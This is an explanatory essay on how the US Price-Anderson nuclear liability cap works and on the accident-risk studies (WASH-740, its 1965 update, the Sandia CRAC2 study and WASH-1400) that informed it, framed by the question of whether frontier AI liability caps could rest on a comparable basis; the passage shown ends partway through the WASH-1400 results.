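# The risk estimates behind nuclear liability caps, and whether frontier AI has a comparable basis

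## What a liability cap is and which numbers it needs

A liability cap is a legal maximum on the total damages payable for one accident. The firm responsible or its insurer pays victims up to that maximum, and victims bear the rest of the harm unless the government compensates them. The United States has capped liability for nuclear power accidents since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. The act, which Congress has amended several times, also requires reactor operators to carry insurance.

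*The Price-Anderson Act*, a 1998 report to Congress by Bailey, Blake and colleagues, describes two aims behind the law. Congress wanted to remove the threat of enormous claims, which was deterring private companies from atomic energy, and to ensure that money would be available to the public after an accident. When Congress set the cap in 1957, no commercial reactor had an accident record. People often treat two official studies of reactor accidents, WASH-740 (1957) and WASH-1400 (1975), as the numerical basis for the cap, although the second appeared eighteen years after the cap was set. Judging what either study could have contributed requires knowing how the scheme works and what sort of number each part of it needs.

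### The American scheme in 2026

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that when a large power reactor releases radiation, its owners are liable for all the damages that courts award to the public, and that they must give up most of their legal defences if the release is severe. The companies that designed, built or supplied the plant share the owners' protection, so a claimant need not work out which of them was at fault. Ordinary property and liability policies in the United States exclude nuclear accidents, so compensation has to come from this scheme.

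The operator's own insurance pays first, up to $500 million for each site. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of insurers that jointly cover a risk too large for any one of them, sells all of this insurance. According to ANI's description of its policy, the limit applies to the site's whole lifetime and does not reset each year.

If claims run past $500 million, every other operator in the country starts to pay as well. Each owes a retrospective premium, a payment that falls due only after an accident somewhere in the industry has exhausted the primary insurance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, puts the most that it can charge at about $158 million per reactor. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, dated July 2025, counts 95 reactors in the arrangement: 94 that operate, and Unit 1 at San Onofre, which no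 longer does but still takes part. The cap is the sum of the two layers:

$500 million + (95 × $158.026 million) ≈ $15.5 billion

If a court finds that even this will not cover the claims, each operator owes a surcharge of up to 5 percent, about $7.9 million per reactor, and the total rises to about $16.3 billion.

Published totals differ slightly, mostly because sources count reactors differently or leave out the surcharge. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators' Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026) gives $15.35 billion before the surcharge, for 94 reactors. A reactor owner's financial filing, in the note *Commitments and Contingencies*, gives $16.3 billion as of 31 December 2025. The underlying amounts have not changed in 2026. The federal regulations as of 13 August (eCFR, 2026) still list $500 million and $158,026,000.

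The number of reactors in the insurance arrangement may now be 96. The NRC lists 95 operating reactors, according to NEI Magazine's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*, including Palisades in Michigan, which regained operational status in 2025 but had yet to restart. If Palisades has joined the arrangement and San Onofre has stayed in, there are 96 participants, and the cap is about $15.7 billion, or $16.4 billion with the surcharge. The figure of 96 is inferred from two separate counts, and the NRC uses 95 participants in its own explanation of the total.

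The industry would need more than six years to pay the second layer in full. No operator has to pay more than $24,714,000 per reactor in a year for one accident, so the industry as a whole would pay about $2.3 billion a year. If an operator fails to pay, the NRC can pay in its place and take a lien on its property.

The Act leaves compensation above the cap undecided. Under its text, as given in OpenJurist's *Indemnification and limitation of liability*, the President has 90 days after a court finds that claims may exceed the cap to send Congress an estimate of the excess and at least one plan for compensating the victims. Congress must then take whatever action it finds necessary, and it has kept the right to tax reactor operators for this purpose. But the Act names no source of funds, and nobody can sue Congress for providing too little.

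The scheme commits government money only for reactors below 100 megawatts of electrical capacity. Their operators get an indemnity of up to $500 million, meaning the government promises to pay claims above their private insurance. Large reactors had the same indemnity until November 1982, when, as Bailey and colleagues recount, the retrospective premiums had grown enough to replace it.

No American nuclear accident since 1957 has produced damages above the primary layer of insurance, so no operator has yet owed a retrospective premium. The most expensive so far, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost the insurers about $71 million in claims and litigation, roughly half of the $140 million of primary cover then available.

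### What insurers mean by an actuarial basis

An actuarial basis is a record of enough independent, similar losses to estimate how often losses occur and how large they are. A motor insurer, for example, can use the records of hundreds of thousands of drivers to estimate how many will claim next year and how much the average claim will cost, without a theory of why people crash.

An insurer needs past losses that are independent, because a thousand claims from one hailstorm are evidence about only one hailstorm. The losses also have to be similar to those the insurer will face next year, or their average will be a poor guide. Someone must have recorded the amounts. How many losses are enough depends on what the insurer wants to know. A few hundred claims may be enough to estimate the average cost of a dented door, but they provide very little information about the one crash in a million that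 destroys a bridge.

An insurer can sell a policy without any of these numbers. Underwriters regularly do so for satellites, film stars' legs and other unusual risks, using judgement and charging extra for what they don't know. The premium is then a real price, but one cannot infer an accident rate from it with any confidence.

### Pricing, sizing and justifying

A liability cap involves three separate tasks: pricing the insured part of the risk, deciding how high the cap should be, and explaining why there should be a cap at all. People who argue about the "basis" of a cap tend to conflate these tasks, but a number that works well for one can be useless for the others.

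A little notation makes this exact. Let f be the frequency of accidents, stated per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). Let L be the loss from an accident, which may be small or vast, and let C be the cap. The symbol E[ ] stands for an average over all the accidents that might happen, each weighted by its probability. Then:

- pure premium = f × E[min(L, C)]
- uncompensated expected harm = f × E[max(L − C, 0)]

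The pure premium is the expected yearly claims under a policy, before expenses, profit and a margin for uncertainty. Here the policy covers losses up to the cap, C. If an insurer's own limit is lower, such as $500 million, that limit replaces C. The insurer pays min(L, C), the smaller of the loss and the cap, and max(L − C, 0) is any loss above the cap. The two add up to L, so their expected yearly values add up to f × E[L], the total expected harm. Changing the cap changes how much of that harm falls below it and how much above, but not the total, unless it also changes how carefully operators run their plants.

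Suppose, as an invented example, that a type of plant has one accident per thousand plant-years. Out of every hundred accidents, ninety cost $100 million each, nine cost $1 billion each, and one costs $50 billion. The law caps liability at $2 billion. The average payment per accident is then 0.90 × $100 million + 0.09 × $1 billion + 0.01 × $2 billion = $200 million, and the pure premium is a thousandth of that, or $200,000 per plant per year. Only the worst accident exceeds the cap, by $48 billion, so the expected harm above the cap is 0.01 × $48 billion = $480 million per accident, or $480,000 per plant per year. The premium therefore covers less than a third of the total expected harm of $680,000 per plant per year.

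Here is what happens when one assumption changes at a time:

| Assumption changed | Pure premium per year | Expected harm above the cap per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $200,000 | $480,000 |
| Accidents half as frequent | $100,000 | $240,000 |
| Worst accident costs $500 billion | $200,000 | $4,980,000 |
| Worst accident is one in 1,000 accidents, with small ones making up the difference | $182,900 | $48,000 |
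| Cap of $10 billion | $280,000 | $400,000 |

In the row with the $500 billion accident, the harm above the cap is ten times larger but the premium is the same, because the insurer pays at most $2 billion either way. Pricing therefore requires only the frequency of losses and their size up to C. Even a perfectly accurate premium is very poor evidence about catastrophes, because an insurer can be right about everything it has promised to pay for without knowing whether the worst case is $50 billion or $500 billion.

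A legislature can choose the size of a cap from the distribution of losses, that is, from how probable each size of loss is. If it wanted the cap to cover 99 accidents in 100, $1 billion would be enough in the example. It can also choose a rule that doesn't refer to accidents, and the present American rule is almost like this. For a large reactor, the primary layer must be "the maximum amount available at reasonable cost and on reasonable terms" from private sources. This amount is the insurance capacity, the largest sum that insurers together will put at risk on one policy or event. When the maximum rose from $450 million to $500 million, the NRC changed its regulation without asking for public comment, saying that the Act left it no discretion. The second layer is a fixed sum per reactor, adjusted for inflation, times the number of reactors.

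That calculation uses neither f nor L. If one reactor leaves the arrangement, the cap falls by about $158 million for all the others, although an accident at any of them would do as much damage as before. Risk estimates may still affect the cap indirectly, since insurers who thought reactors were very dangerous would presumably offer less than $500 million. It is hard to tell from the outside how large that effect is.

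The insurance required for a small reactor depends partly on the hazard it poses. It is $185 per thermal kilowatt of the reactor's power, multiplied by a factor between 1 and 2 that depends on how many people live nearby, with a minimum of $4.5 million and a maximum of $74 million. A reactor of 200 thermal megawatts needs $37 million of cover in a sparsely populated area and $74 million near a large population. Power and population are crude proxies for how much harm a release could do, and the formula doesn't include the probability of a release.

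A government can guarantee a fund for victims without capping liability, as Japan and Switzerland do. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's table, both countries leave a nuclear operator's liability unlimited but require insurance or other security, of ¥120 billion for a large Japanese reactor and €1.2 billion for a Swiss plant. France, by contrast, limits an operator's liability to €700 million.

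The last job, justifying a cap at all, requires some view of the harm above C. Critics of the Price-Anderson Act call it a subsidy, because operators escape part of the cost of the worst accidents. The second formula gives the size of the subsidy they mean, which is $480,000 per plant per year in the invented example. Supporters reply that victims are assured of money, perhaps sooner than through ordinary litigation, and that the industry would not exist without the cap. Bailey and colleagues report that utilities and suppliers said they would probably stay out of nuclear power without some limit on liability. This is relevant evidence, but it comes from the companies that the limit protects, and it does not show whether they would have accepted a limit twice as high.

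Even under unlimited liability, a company can pay only what it has. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 caused more than $90 billion in damages, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, and the Japanese government had to provide money. The Service puts the liability limit for a similar accident at three American reactors on one site at $47.8 billion, counting a separate second layer for each reactor, so harm could exceed the cap. A defender of the cap needs only a rough estimate of the expected harm above it, but it matters a great deal whether that figure is closer to $48,000 or $5 million a year.

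### How little a clean record proves

Years of safe operation can supply the missing accident frequency, but slowly. Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, if no accident has happened in n years, we can be 95 percent confident that the yearly rate is below about 3/n.

If the true accident rate is f per year and the years are independent, the probability of n years without an accident is (1 − f)^n, which for small f is close to e^(−fn). That probability falls to 5 percent when fn reaches about 3, so if the rate were higher than 3/n, a clean record would have had less than a 5 percent chance of occurring. The years can be reactor-years if the reactors are alike and fail independently of one another.

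Thirty accident-free reactor-years therefore rule out only rates above one in ten per year. A fleet of 95 reactors running for forty years would accumulate 3,800 reactor-years, and an accident-free record would bound the rate at about one in 1,270 per reactor per year. The fleet's chance of an accident could still be as high as 7.5 percent each year. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 accident-free reactor-years, or about 316 years for the same fleet.

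Harm above a cap is harder still to estimate. In the invented example, one accident in a hundred exceeds the cap, so such accidents happen once in 100,000 plant-years. Showing that they are no more frequent than that would take 300,000 plant-years without one. Even then, the record would contain no information on whether the worst accident costs $50 billion or ten times as much. A new technology starts with almost no operating record, and if engineers keep changing the design, years spent operating the old design may not count towards the new one.

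Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. Anyone who wants to cap their developers' liability faces the same three jobs of pricing, sizing and justifying the cap. Are there loss records, risk models or insurers' prices that could be used for any of these? If not, is frontier AI in a worse position than nuclear power was in 1957?

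## Worst-case damage studies from WASH-740 onward

With no accidents to learn from, the United States government began by calculating how much harm a reactor accident could do. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency that then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, published *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually called WASH-740 after its document code. WASH-740 is a consequence study, meaning that it assumes an accident has happened and estimates the harm that would follow. This gives a value for L, the loss from an accident. WASH-740 offered very little on f, the frequency of accidents, and openly acknowledged this.

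### The accidents that Brookhaven imagined

Senator Clinton Anderson asked for the WASH-740 study in July 1956, while gathering information for the bill that became the Price-Anderson Act. Two AEC officials, Harold Price and Frank Pittman, had outlined a plan by mid-August, according to *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), an official history of early nuclear regulation. Price and Pittman warned that on many crucial points the existing information would "permit us to do little more than make intelligent guesses". They had only fragmentary evidence on how violently a malfunctioning reactor would explode, what fraction of its radioactive contents would escape, and how the air would spread them.

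The AEC gave the work to Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, which a group of universities ran under contract. Kenneth Downes, an engineer and physicist, led the team. They based the study on a hypothetical reactor that produced 500 megawatts of heat, enough for 100 to 200 megawatts of electricity, which was large for 1957. They assumed it was near a large body of water, about thirty miles from a major city, on a site with a 2,000-foot boundary. It had a containment building, a gastight shell designed to keep radioactive material in if the reactor failed. They also assumed that every accident happened after 180 days of operation, when the core would contain essentially its full stock of fission products, the radioactive atoms left over when uranium splits.

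The team then worked through three releases, in 1957 dollars:

| What escapes from the containment | Deaths | Injuries | Public losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None likely | None likely | The cost of evacuation and of land that people could not use |
| All the xenon, krypton, bromine and iodine, and 1 percent of the strontium | 2 to 900 | 10 to 13,000 | Property damage of $0 to $205,000 |
| Half of all the fission products | 0 to 3,400 | 0 to 43,000 | Property damage of $500,000 to about $7 billion |

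The first row applies under the best conditions. The other two rows give ranges because the team considered dry and rainy weather, by day and by night, and two size distributions for the radioactive particles. For the same release of half the fission products, property damage varied by a factor of 14,000 and deaths ranged from none to thousands.

The figures people quote from WASH-740 (3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in damage) are the top of each range for the worst of its three cases. They assume that half of the fission products leave the core, the containment fails, and the weather is about as harmful as it can be. The three maximums may come from different weather conditions.

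The $205,000 in the second row looks low beside 900 deaths, possibly because xenon and krypton are gases that don't settle on the ground and most radioactive iodine decays within weeks. A release like this could harm many people as it passed without ruining much land. The dollar figures cover property, and the families of the dead would have claims too, so the figures shouldn't be read as the total that a court would award.

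WASH-740 did not treat $7 billion as a maximum. It used pessimistic values where uncertainty was high, but added that certain weather, combined with other extremely adverse conditions, could do more damage than its worst case. Mazuzan and Walker explain that it set no upper limit because the existing data provided no way to calculate one. The abstract in the official catalogue, however, describes the subject as the effects of "the worst possible reactor accidents".

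### Asking experts for a probability

Downes's team also considered three ways to estimate how likely these accidents were. The first was to use operating experience. Reactors had run since 1942 with what the team called a "remarkable safety record", but this was too little experience to support a statistical estimate. The second was to give a number to each factor that might cause or prevent an accident and then combine the numbers. The team could list the factors but had no dependable numbers for most of them, such as how radiation would weaken reactor materials over many years, or when hot metal in the core would react explosively with water.

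That left the opinions of people who knew about reactors, and many of these were reluctant to give a number. Some thought that nobody could calculate such a thing. Others were afraid that any figure would make them look more confident than they were. The few who did answer gave estimates for three grades of accident, each per reactor-year:

- **Major core damage, with no release outside the reactor vessel:** one in 100 to one in 10,000.
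- **A significant release outside the vessel, which the containment holds:** one in 1,000 to one in 10,000.
- **A major release outside the containment:** one in 100,000 to one in a billion.

The authors described these answers as the experts' degree of "feeling" and warned that they had "no demonstrable basis in fact".

The experts differed by a factor of 10 on how often a release would reach the containment, and by a factor of 10,000 on how often one would get past it. Most of their disagreement seems to have been about whether the containment would hold. Brookhaven's damage figures also depend on that, since the public suffers very little in the first of its three cases and can suffer enormously in the third.

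*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) summarises the poll as putting the probability of the worst accident at around one in a million (10^-6) per reactor-year. WASH-740 itself gives a range from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, as two official histories confirm. One in a million is ten times lower than the most pessimistic answer and a thousand times higher than the most optimistic one. Choosing any single value also seems at odds with WASH-740's statement that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude" of the probability.

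WASH-740 made one calculation with its probability estimates, which it called highly speculative. It assumed that 100 reactors were running, that each had the most pessimistic chance of a major release, one in 100,000 a year, and that each accident killed 3,000 people. This comes to three expected deaths a year, or a one in fifty million chance of death per person each year, compared with about one in 5,000 for an American dying in a car accident. The comparison is only as reliable as the one in 100,000 estimate, and it doesn't cover property damage.

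The public mostly remembered the damage estimates. Time magazine later wrote that WASH-740 was full of careful qualifications, but that its graphic example had probably done more to turn people against nuclear plants than any other argument from the critics. Dixy Lee Ray, who chaired the AEC in the 1970s, called the report an "albatross around our necks".

### The update of 1964–65

In 1964, Congress was soon due to consider extending the Price-Anderson Act. At a hearing that year, Representative Chet Holifield asked an AEC commissioner, apparently in passing, whether the agency would update the Brookhaven study, and the commissioner said it would. *Containing the Atom*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history of the period, devotes much of a chapter to the trouble this caused.

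Some AEC staff expected the new results to be less alarming, since engineers had learned a lot about reactors since 1957 and had added safety features. But reactors had also grown. Oyster Creek in New Jersey would produce 515 megawatts of electricity and Connecticut Yankee 550. For the update, Brookhaven modelled a reactor of 1,000 megawatts, five to ten times the size of the one in the original study. A more powerful reactor holds more fission products, so it releases more if the same fraction escapes.

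Downes, who again led the work, looked for the most pessimistic accident "that cannot be shown false". His team assumed that the core melted and fell to the bottom of its vessel, that every engineered safeguard failed, and that the containment had a large hole in it. One estimate was that 45,000 people could die. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* adds a figure of 100,000 injuries. Brookhaven estimated $17 billion in damage and significant contamination over 10,000 to 100,000 square kilometres. At one meeting Downes compared this area to the state of Pennsylvania.

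These estimates changed a great deal during the work. In December 1964 the Brookhaven scientists indicated that the worst consequences would be forty to a hundred times those of 1957. Yet the estimate of $17 billion in damage is only about 2.4 times the 1957 figure of $7 billion, and the estimate of 45,000 deaths is about thirteen times the 1957 figure of 3,400. Even when the accident was assumed to happen, experts working on the same model could differ considerably about how much damage it would do.

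AEC officials disliked the results, and several looked for assumptions that would improve them. William Cottrell of Oak Ridge National Laboratory complained that Brookhaven had left out Oak Ridge experiments that he thought would have significantly reduced the estimated release. He may have had a point, as Brookhaven had chosen not to count the safety features at all. Downes replied to such criticisms that the features were unproven, insignificant or potentially defective. But assuming that the containment worked would have caused a different problem for the AEC, because the study would then have estimated that almost nothing reached the public. The coal industry, which was lobbying against the Price-Anderson Act, could have asked why nuclear plants needed it.

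Brookhaven's scientists declined to estimate a probability, so Clifford Beck, the official in charge of the update, arranged for a contractor, the Planning Research Corporation, to do it. Using data from 1,500 U.S. reactor-years, the firm's experts concluded with 95 percent confidence that the chance of a catastrophe was at most one in 500 per reactor-year.

The rule of three gives this figure for 1,500 years without a catastrophe, since 3/1,500 = 1/500. It is an upper bound, though people sometimes repeat it as if the firm had predicted one accident in every 500 years of operation. The firm's experts believed the real chance was smaller but said they had too little data to show it. They wrote that if the chance were as high as one in 500, "there would be serious reservations about the safety of nuclear reactors".

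A second estimate combined judgement, failure data and block diagrams of reactor systems. It put the probability of an accident between 10^-8 and 10^-16 per reactor-year, which is between one accident in 100 million years of operation and one in ten million billion years, roughly 700,000 times the age of the universe.

Wellock reports that the AEC's regulatory staff thought these estimates useless. The one in 500 was probably true as an upper bound but far too weak to reassure anyone, because it allowed two major accidents a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. The second estimate was too low to believe. Its pessimistic end implied that a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had just one accident, and its optimistic end was one accident in ten million billion years. Yet Beck's own draft mentioned hundreds of minor incidents in the previous seven years, including several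 in which cracks or corrosion in pressure vessels, pipes, valves and control rods could have led to something serious.

The two estimates differ by a factor of at least 200,000 and at most 20 trillion. Neither could be used to correct the other, because the first was based only on the accident record, the second was based largely on engineers' beliefs about their designs, and there were far too few reactor-years of operation to check those beliefs.

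The AEC never published the update. Beck had suggested printing a short summary first and the detailed numbers several months later. Industry representatives wanted to disclose less than that, while one commissioner, John Palfrey, favored disclosing more. Palfrey pointed out that the AEC was considering reactors in cities, on the grounds that their safeguards were reliable, while arguing that manufacturers could not bear the risk without government protection. He said that holding back the report would look even worse. In June 1965 the AEC told Congress, in a two-page letter without figures, that a major accident was now even less likely but that the damage could be "substantially more" than in the original report.

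The agency also refused later requests for the update, including one from Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, forced the update's release in 1973 with a Freedom of Information Act request, according to the antinuclear newsletter Nuclear Monitor (2007).

### The Sandia study of 1982

WASH-740 described a single imaginary reactor at an imaginary site. By the early 1980s, Sandia National Laboratories had repeated this kind of calculation for every real plant in the country, using a computer program called CRAC2 (Calculation of Reactor Accident Consequences). Sandia did the work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the results became public in November 1982 after pressure from Congressman Ed Markey, a House committee and, again, the Union of Concerned Scientists.

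The following peak figures come from *Figures From The CRAC-2 Report*, a copy of the results from CCNR, an antinuclear group. They assume a worst-case meltdown in the worst weather, and costs are in 1982 dollars. Early deaths are those from acute radiation exposure, not later cancers.

| Reactor | Early deaths | Cancer deaths | Property damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salem 1, New Jersey | 100,000 | 40,000 | $135 billion |
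| Indian Point 3, New York | 50,000 | 14,000 | $314 billion |
| Dresden 2, Illinois | 42,000 | 13,000 | $87.4 billion |
| Dresden 1, Illinois | 6,000 | 5,000 | $23.5 billion |
| Vogtle 1, Georgia | 200 | 4,000 | $70.3 billion |

The two Dresden reactors are on the same site, but the second is about four times as powerful as the first. Its estimated peak early deaths are seven times as high and its estimated property damage is nearly four times as high, which is consistent with what Brookhaven found when it increased the size of its hypothetical reactor.

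Location affects some of the results even more. Salem's peak early deaths are 500 times Vogtle's, but its property damage is only about twice as large. Indian Point, near New York City, has half Salem's peak early deaths and more than twice its property damage. A legislature would therefore rank plants differently by possible deaths than by possible property claims, and a single national figure like $7 billion does not show these differences between plants.

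The method still started from an assumed disaster. In 2007, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission announced a replacement, its official Farouk Eltawila said the old studies were "so conservative that their predictions are not useful" for guiding public policy. Nuclear Monitor suspected the agency simply wanted smaller numbers. Eltawila's criticism is reasonable if someone uses the peak figures to forecast what a typical accident would cost, but it is much weaker if the question is whether an accident could exhaust a given fund, because answering that requires looking at the bad cases.

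### From a damage figure to a price

Converting $7 billion in damage into a yearly cost requires multiplying it by a probability. At one in a million, the expected damage is $7,000 per reactor-year. At one in 500, it is $14 million, which is 2,000 times as much.

Here is the calculation for the probabilities that the AEC had collected by 1965. The last column shows the expected claims on a policy that pays no more than $60 million, which was the most that private insurers offered in 1957:

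| Probability per reactor-year | Origin | Expected damage at $7 billion | Expected claims on a $60 million policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | Planning Research Corporation's upper bound | $14 million | $120,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | Most pessimistic answer in WASH-740 | $70,000 | $600 |
| 1 in a million | Round number in later accounts | $7,000 | $60 |
| 1 in a billion | Most optimistic answer in WASH-740 | $7 | 6 cents |
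| 1 in 10^16 | Lowest estimate of 1965 | Less than a ten-thousandth of a cent | Practically nothing |

All of these are crude. The experts in WASH-740 estimated the chance of a major release, but in most weather such a release would cause less than $7 billion in damage, so multiplying that chance by $7 billion overstates the expected damage from major releases. But the calculation leaves out all smaller accidents, which would matter a great deal to an insurer with a $60 million limit because they are probably more common. Brookhaven gave ranges of damage for three releases but no probabilities for the amounts within those ranges.

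Using the update's $17 billion would multiply every figure in the third column by about 2.4 but would not change the last column, because of the insurer's limit.

WASH-740 showed Congress that the harm from an accident might far exceed any sum under discussion. Its worst case was more than twelve times the $560 million at which the 1957 law capped liability. Even if Brookhaven had overestimated the damage by a factor of ten, the worst case would still have exceeded the cap, so Congress did not need a precise model to see that victims might go uncompensated.

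A worst-case damage figure doesn't settle how much the cap was worth to the industry, because that also depends on how likely the accident is. Even the Union of Concerned Scientists, a critic of the industry, wrote in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (2000) that "consequences alone do not define risk". A $7 billion loss would exceed the cap by $6.44 billion. If the chance of such an accident is one in a million per reactor-year, the expected uncompensated harm is $6,440 per reactor-year, which a utility would hardly notice. At one in 500, it is about $12.9 million, which might have decided whether anyone built reactors.

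By 1972 the AEC's staff had reached much the same view. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser who was helping plan the study that became WASH-1400, wanted it to include probabilities, though he doubted anyone knew how to calculate them. Without them, he wrote, the study "would be another WASH-740 with the risk still unquantified".

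## Probabilistic risk assessment in WASH-1400 and how its estimates held up

In August 1972 the AEC's chairman told Congress that the agency had begun a new study of reactor accidents. The AEC meant to use it to decide whether to recommend extending or changing the Price-Anderson Act, according to a statement that Hendrie (1979), a later chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), sent to Congress. Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the study, and Saul Levine of the AEC's staff managed it day to day. About sixty people worked on it for three years, and it cost about $4 million. Congress abolished the AEC in the meantime, so its successor, the NRC, published the final edition as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400.

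WASH-1400 was the first full probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of nuclear power. A PRA uses the rates of equipment failure and human error to estimate how likely accidents are, and combines those probabilities with estimates of the harm the accidents would cause. WASH-740 had estimated only the harm carefully.

Engineers had wanted such a method for twenty years. In *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, Bartel (2016) describes a 1953 memorandum by the head of statistics at Hanford, where General Electric (GE) ran reactors that made plutonium for weapons. The statistician proposed treating a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, estimating the probability of each link, and combining them. GE found within eight months that it couldn't get realistic numbers this way, because its staff had trouble imagining all the paths to failure and none of its statisticians or engineers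 knew both statistics and reactors.

By 1972 computers were faster, reactors had produced more operating data, and engineers had fault trees, which Bell Labs had developed in 1962 for the American ballistic missile programme.

### How the calculation works

An analyst starts with an initiating event, such as a broken pipe or a loss of grid power, and asks what could happen next. Even after the chain reaction is shut down, radioactive atoms in the fuel keep producing heat, and the fuel eventually melts if nothing removes that heat. An event tree traces what could follow the initiating event. It branches wherever a safety system can work or fail, and each path leads to its own outcome.

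Suppose, as an invented example, that a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years. When it does, emergency cooling fails 2 times in 10,000, and the core melts. In one melt out of ten, the containment bursts early, before most of the radioactive material has settled inside. The event tree then has three paths:

| Emergency cooling | Containment | Outcome | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | Core survives | About 1 in 1,000 reactor-years |
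| Fails | Holds for some time | Core melts, small release | About 1 in 5.6 million |
| Fails | Bursts early | Core melts, large release | 1 in 50 million |

The figure of 2 in 10,000 comes from a fault tree, which runs backwards. The analyst writes down a failure, such as "no emergency water reaches the core", asks what could cause it, and then asks what could cause each of those causes, until only parts and actions with known failure rates are left. Where several things must all go wrong, the tree has an "and" gate, and the analyst multiplies their probabilities. Where any one of them would be enough, it has an "or" gate, and the analyst adds them. (Adding is slightly wrong, because two causes could occur together, but the error is negligible when both are rare.)

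In the example, the plant has two emergency pumps, either of which could cool the core alone, and both feed water through the same valve. Each pump fails to start once in 100 attempts. Once in 10,000 times, a worker has left the valve closed after maintenance and nobody has noticed. Then:

- both pumps fail: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001
- no water reaches the core: 0.0001 + 0.0001 = 0.0002

The method is attractive because it can use data on failed parts to estimate the probability that a cooling system will fail, even if the whole system has never failed.

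Rasmussen's team drew event trees with thousands of paths. They took failure rates for pumps, pipes and valves from reactor records, or from other industries where reactors had too little history. They also allowed for mistakes by operators and maintenance workers, and used engineering judgement where there were no data.

The team then estimated how much harm a melted core would cause. For each path, they combined an estimate of how much radioactive material would escape with weather records from reactor sites, census data on the people living nearby, and a model of how quickly those people would leave. A computer worked through 140,000 combinations of release, weather and population. Adding up the probabilities of all the combinations in which at least 100 people die, for example, gives the chance of an accident that bad. Repeating this for other numbers of deaths produces a curve, and the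 same method produces one for property damage.

### When failures share a cause

Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 gives the probability that both pumps fail only if one pump's failure doesn't change the probability of the other's. Real pumps often fail together, for example because the same crew fitted the same wrong part to both or because a fire burned through both power cables.

Suppose that 5 percent of pump failures in the example come from a cause that disables every pump at once. The chance of a shared failure is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, which is already five times the whole probability that the analyst calculated for losing both pumps. Here is what happens when the plant adds a third pump:

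| Emergency pumps | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Two | 0.0001 | 0.00059 |
| Three | 0.000001 | 0.00050 |

If the 5 percent is right, the third pump reduces the risk by about 15 percent. An analyst who ignored shared causes would calculate a hundredfold reduction, and would now underestimate the risk by a factor of 500. The error grows with each extra pump, so it is largest for the most heavily protected systems, which matter most in a reactor.

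The nuclear industry had already made this mistake. A reactor's emergency shutdown, or scram, pushes control rods into the core to stop the chain reaction. Wellock reports that GE put the chance of an ordinary disturbance followed by a failed scram at less than one in 400 trillion, a figure Hanauer called "nonsense". E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety advisers, thought that scrams failed about once in a thousand attempts, because one electrical fire or manufacturing defect could defeat all the backups. Such a defect had already disabled the scram relays at a reactor in West Germany.

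Rasmussen's team knew about the problem, but some of their solutions were little better than guesses. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) gives the example of three neighbouring control rods that all fail to move. One rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods failed independently, all three would fail together once in a trillion attempts (10^-12). If one failure in a hundred affected all the rods, they would fail together once in a million (10^-6). Rasmussen's team treated these figures as lower and upper bounds and took their geometric mean, the square root of their product, which is one in a billion (10^-9).

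That step has no justification in how control rods behave. An ordinary average of the same two bounds is about one in two million, 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". They preferred an NRC staff estimate based on one scram system found out of order in 659 reactor-years of experience. If monthly tests would catch such a fault after about two weeks on average, a scram would fail about 6 times in 100,000 attempts, four or five times WASH-1400's estimate.

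### Frequent meltdowns with mild consequences

The team published a draft in August 1974 and the final edition in October 1975. According to Wellock, the draft put the chance of a core melt at one in 17,000 per reactor-year. The final edition gives about one in 20,000. At that rate, the 100 reactors the team expected to be running by about 1980 would have one core melt every 200 years.

These results surprised even Rasmussen. During the arguments over scram failures, AEC staff had adopted an informal goal of a one-in-a-million chance of a major accident per reactor-year, and many people in the industry believed that reactors already met it. In May 1973, before doing much work on fault trees, Rasmussen had given the AEC a rough estimate of one in a million for a core melt with serious health effects. The core melt frequency he finally calculated was 50 to 60 times that figure.

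WASH-1400 also found that most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and failures with a shared cause, rather than the sudden rupture of a large pipe, which designers had concentrated on. Large ruptures were much rarer, and the other failures could still melt the core.

But the team also found that a typical core melt would do little harm outside the plant. The molten core would probably melt through the concrete floor into the ground, where the soil would trap most of the radioactive material. By then, much of the airborne material in the containment would have settled on surfaces or been washed out by sprays. An accident would kill many people only if the containment burst early, the wind carried the release towards a populated area, and the people there didn't leave in time. The most likely result of a core melt was less than one death and less than $1 million in property damage,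 not counting damage to the plant.

WASH-1400 gives these points on the curves for one reactor, in dollars of the time:

| Chance per reactor-year | Deaths within about a year | Property damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | Most likely none | Most likely under $1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | Most likely none | $150 million |
| 1 in 1 million | Fewer than 10 | $1 billion |
| 1 in 3 million | 10 or more | Over $1 billion |
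| 1 in 10 million | 100 or more | Over $1 billion |
| 1 in 100 million | 1,000 or more | Over $1 billion |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3,300, the largest value | $14 billion, the largest value |

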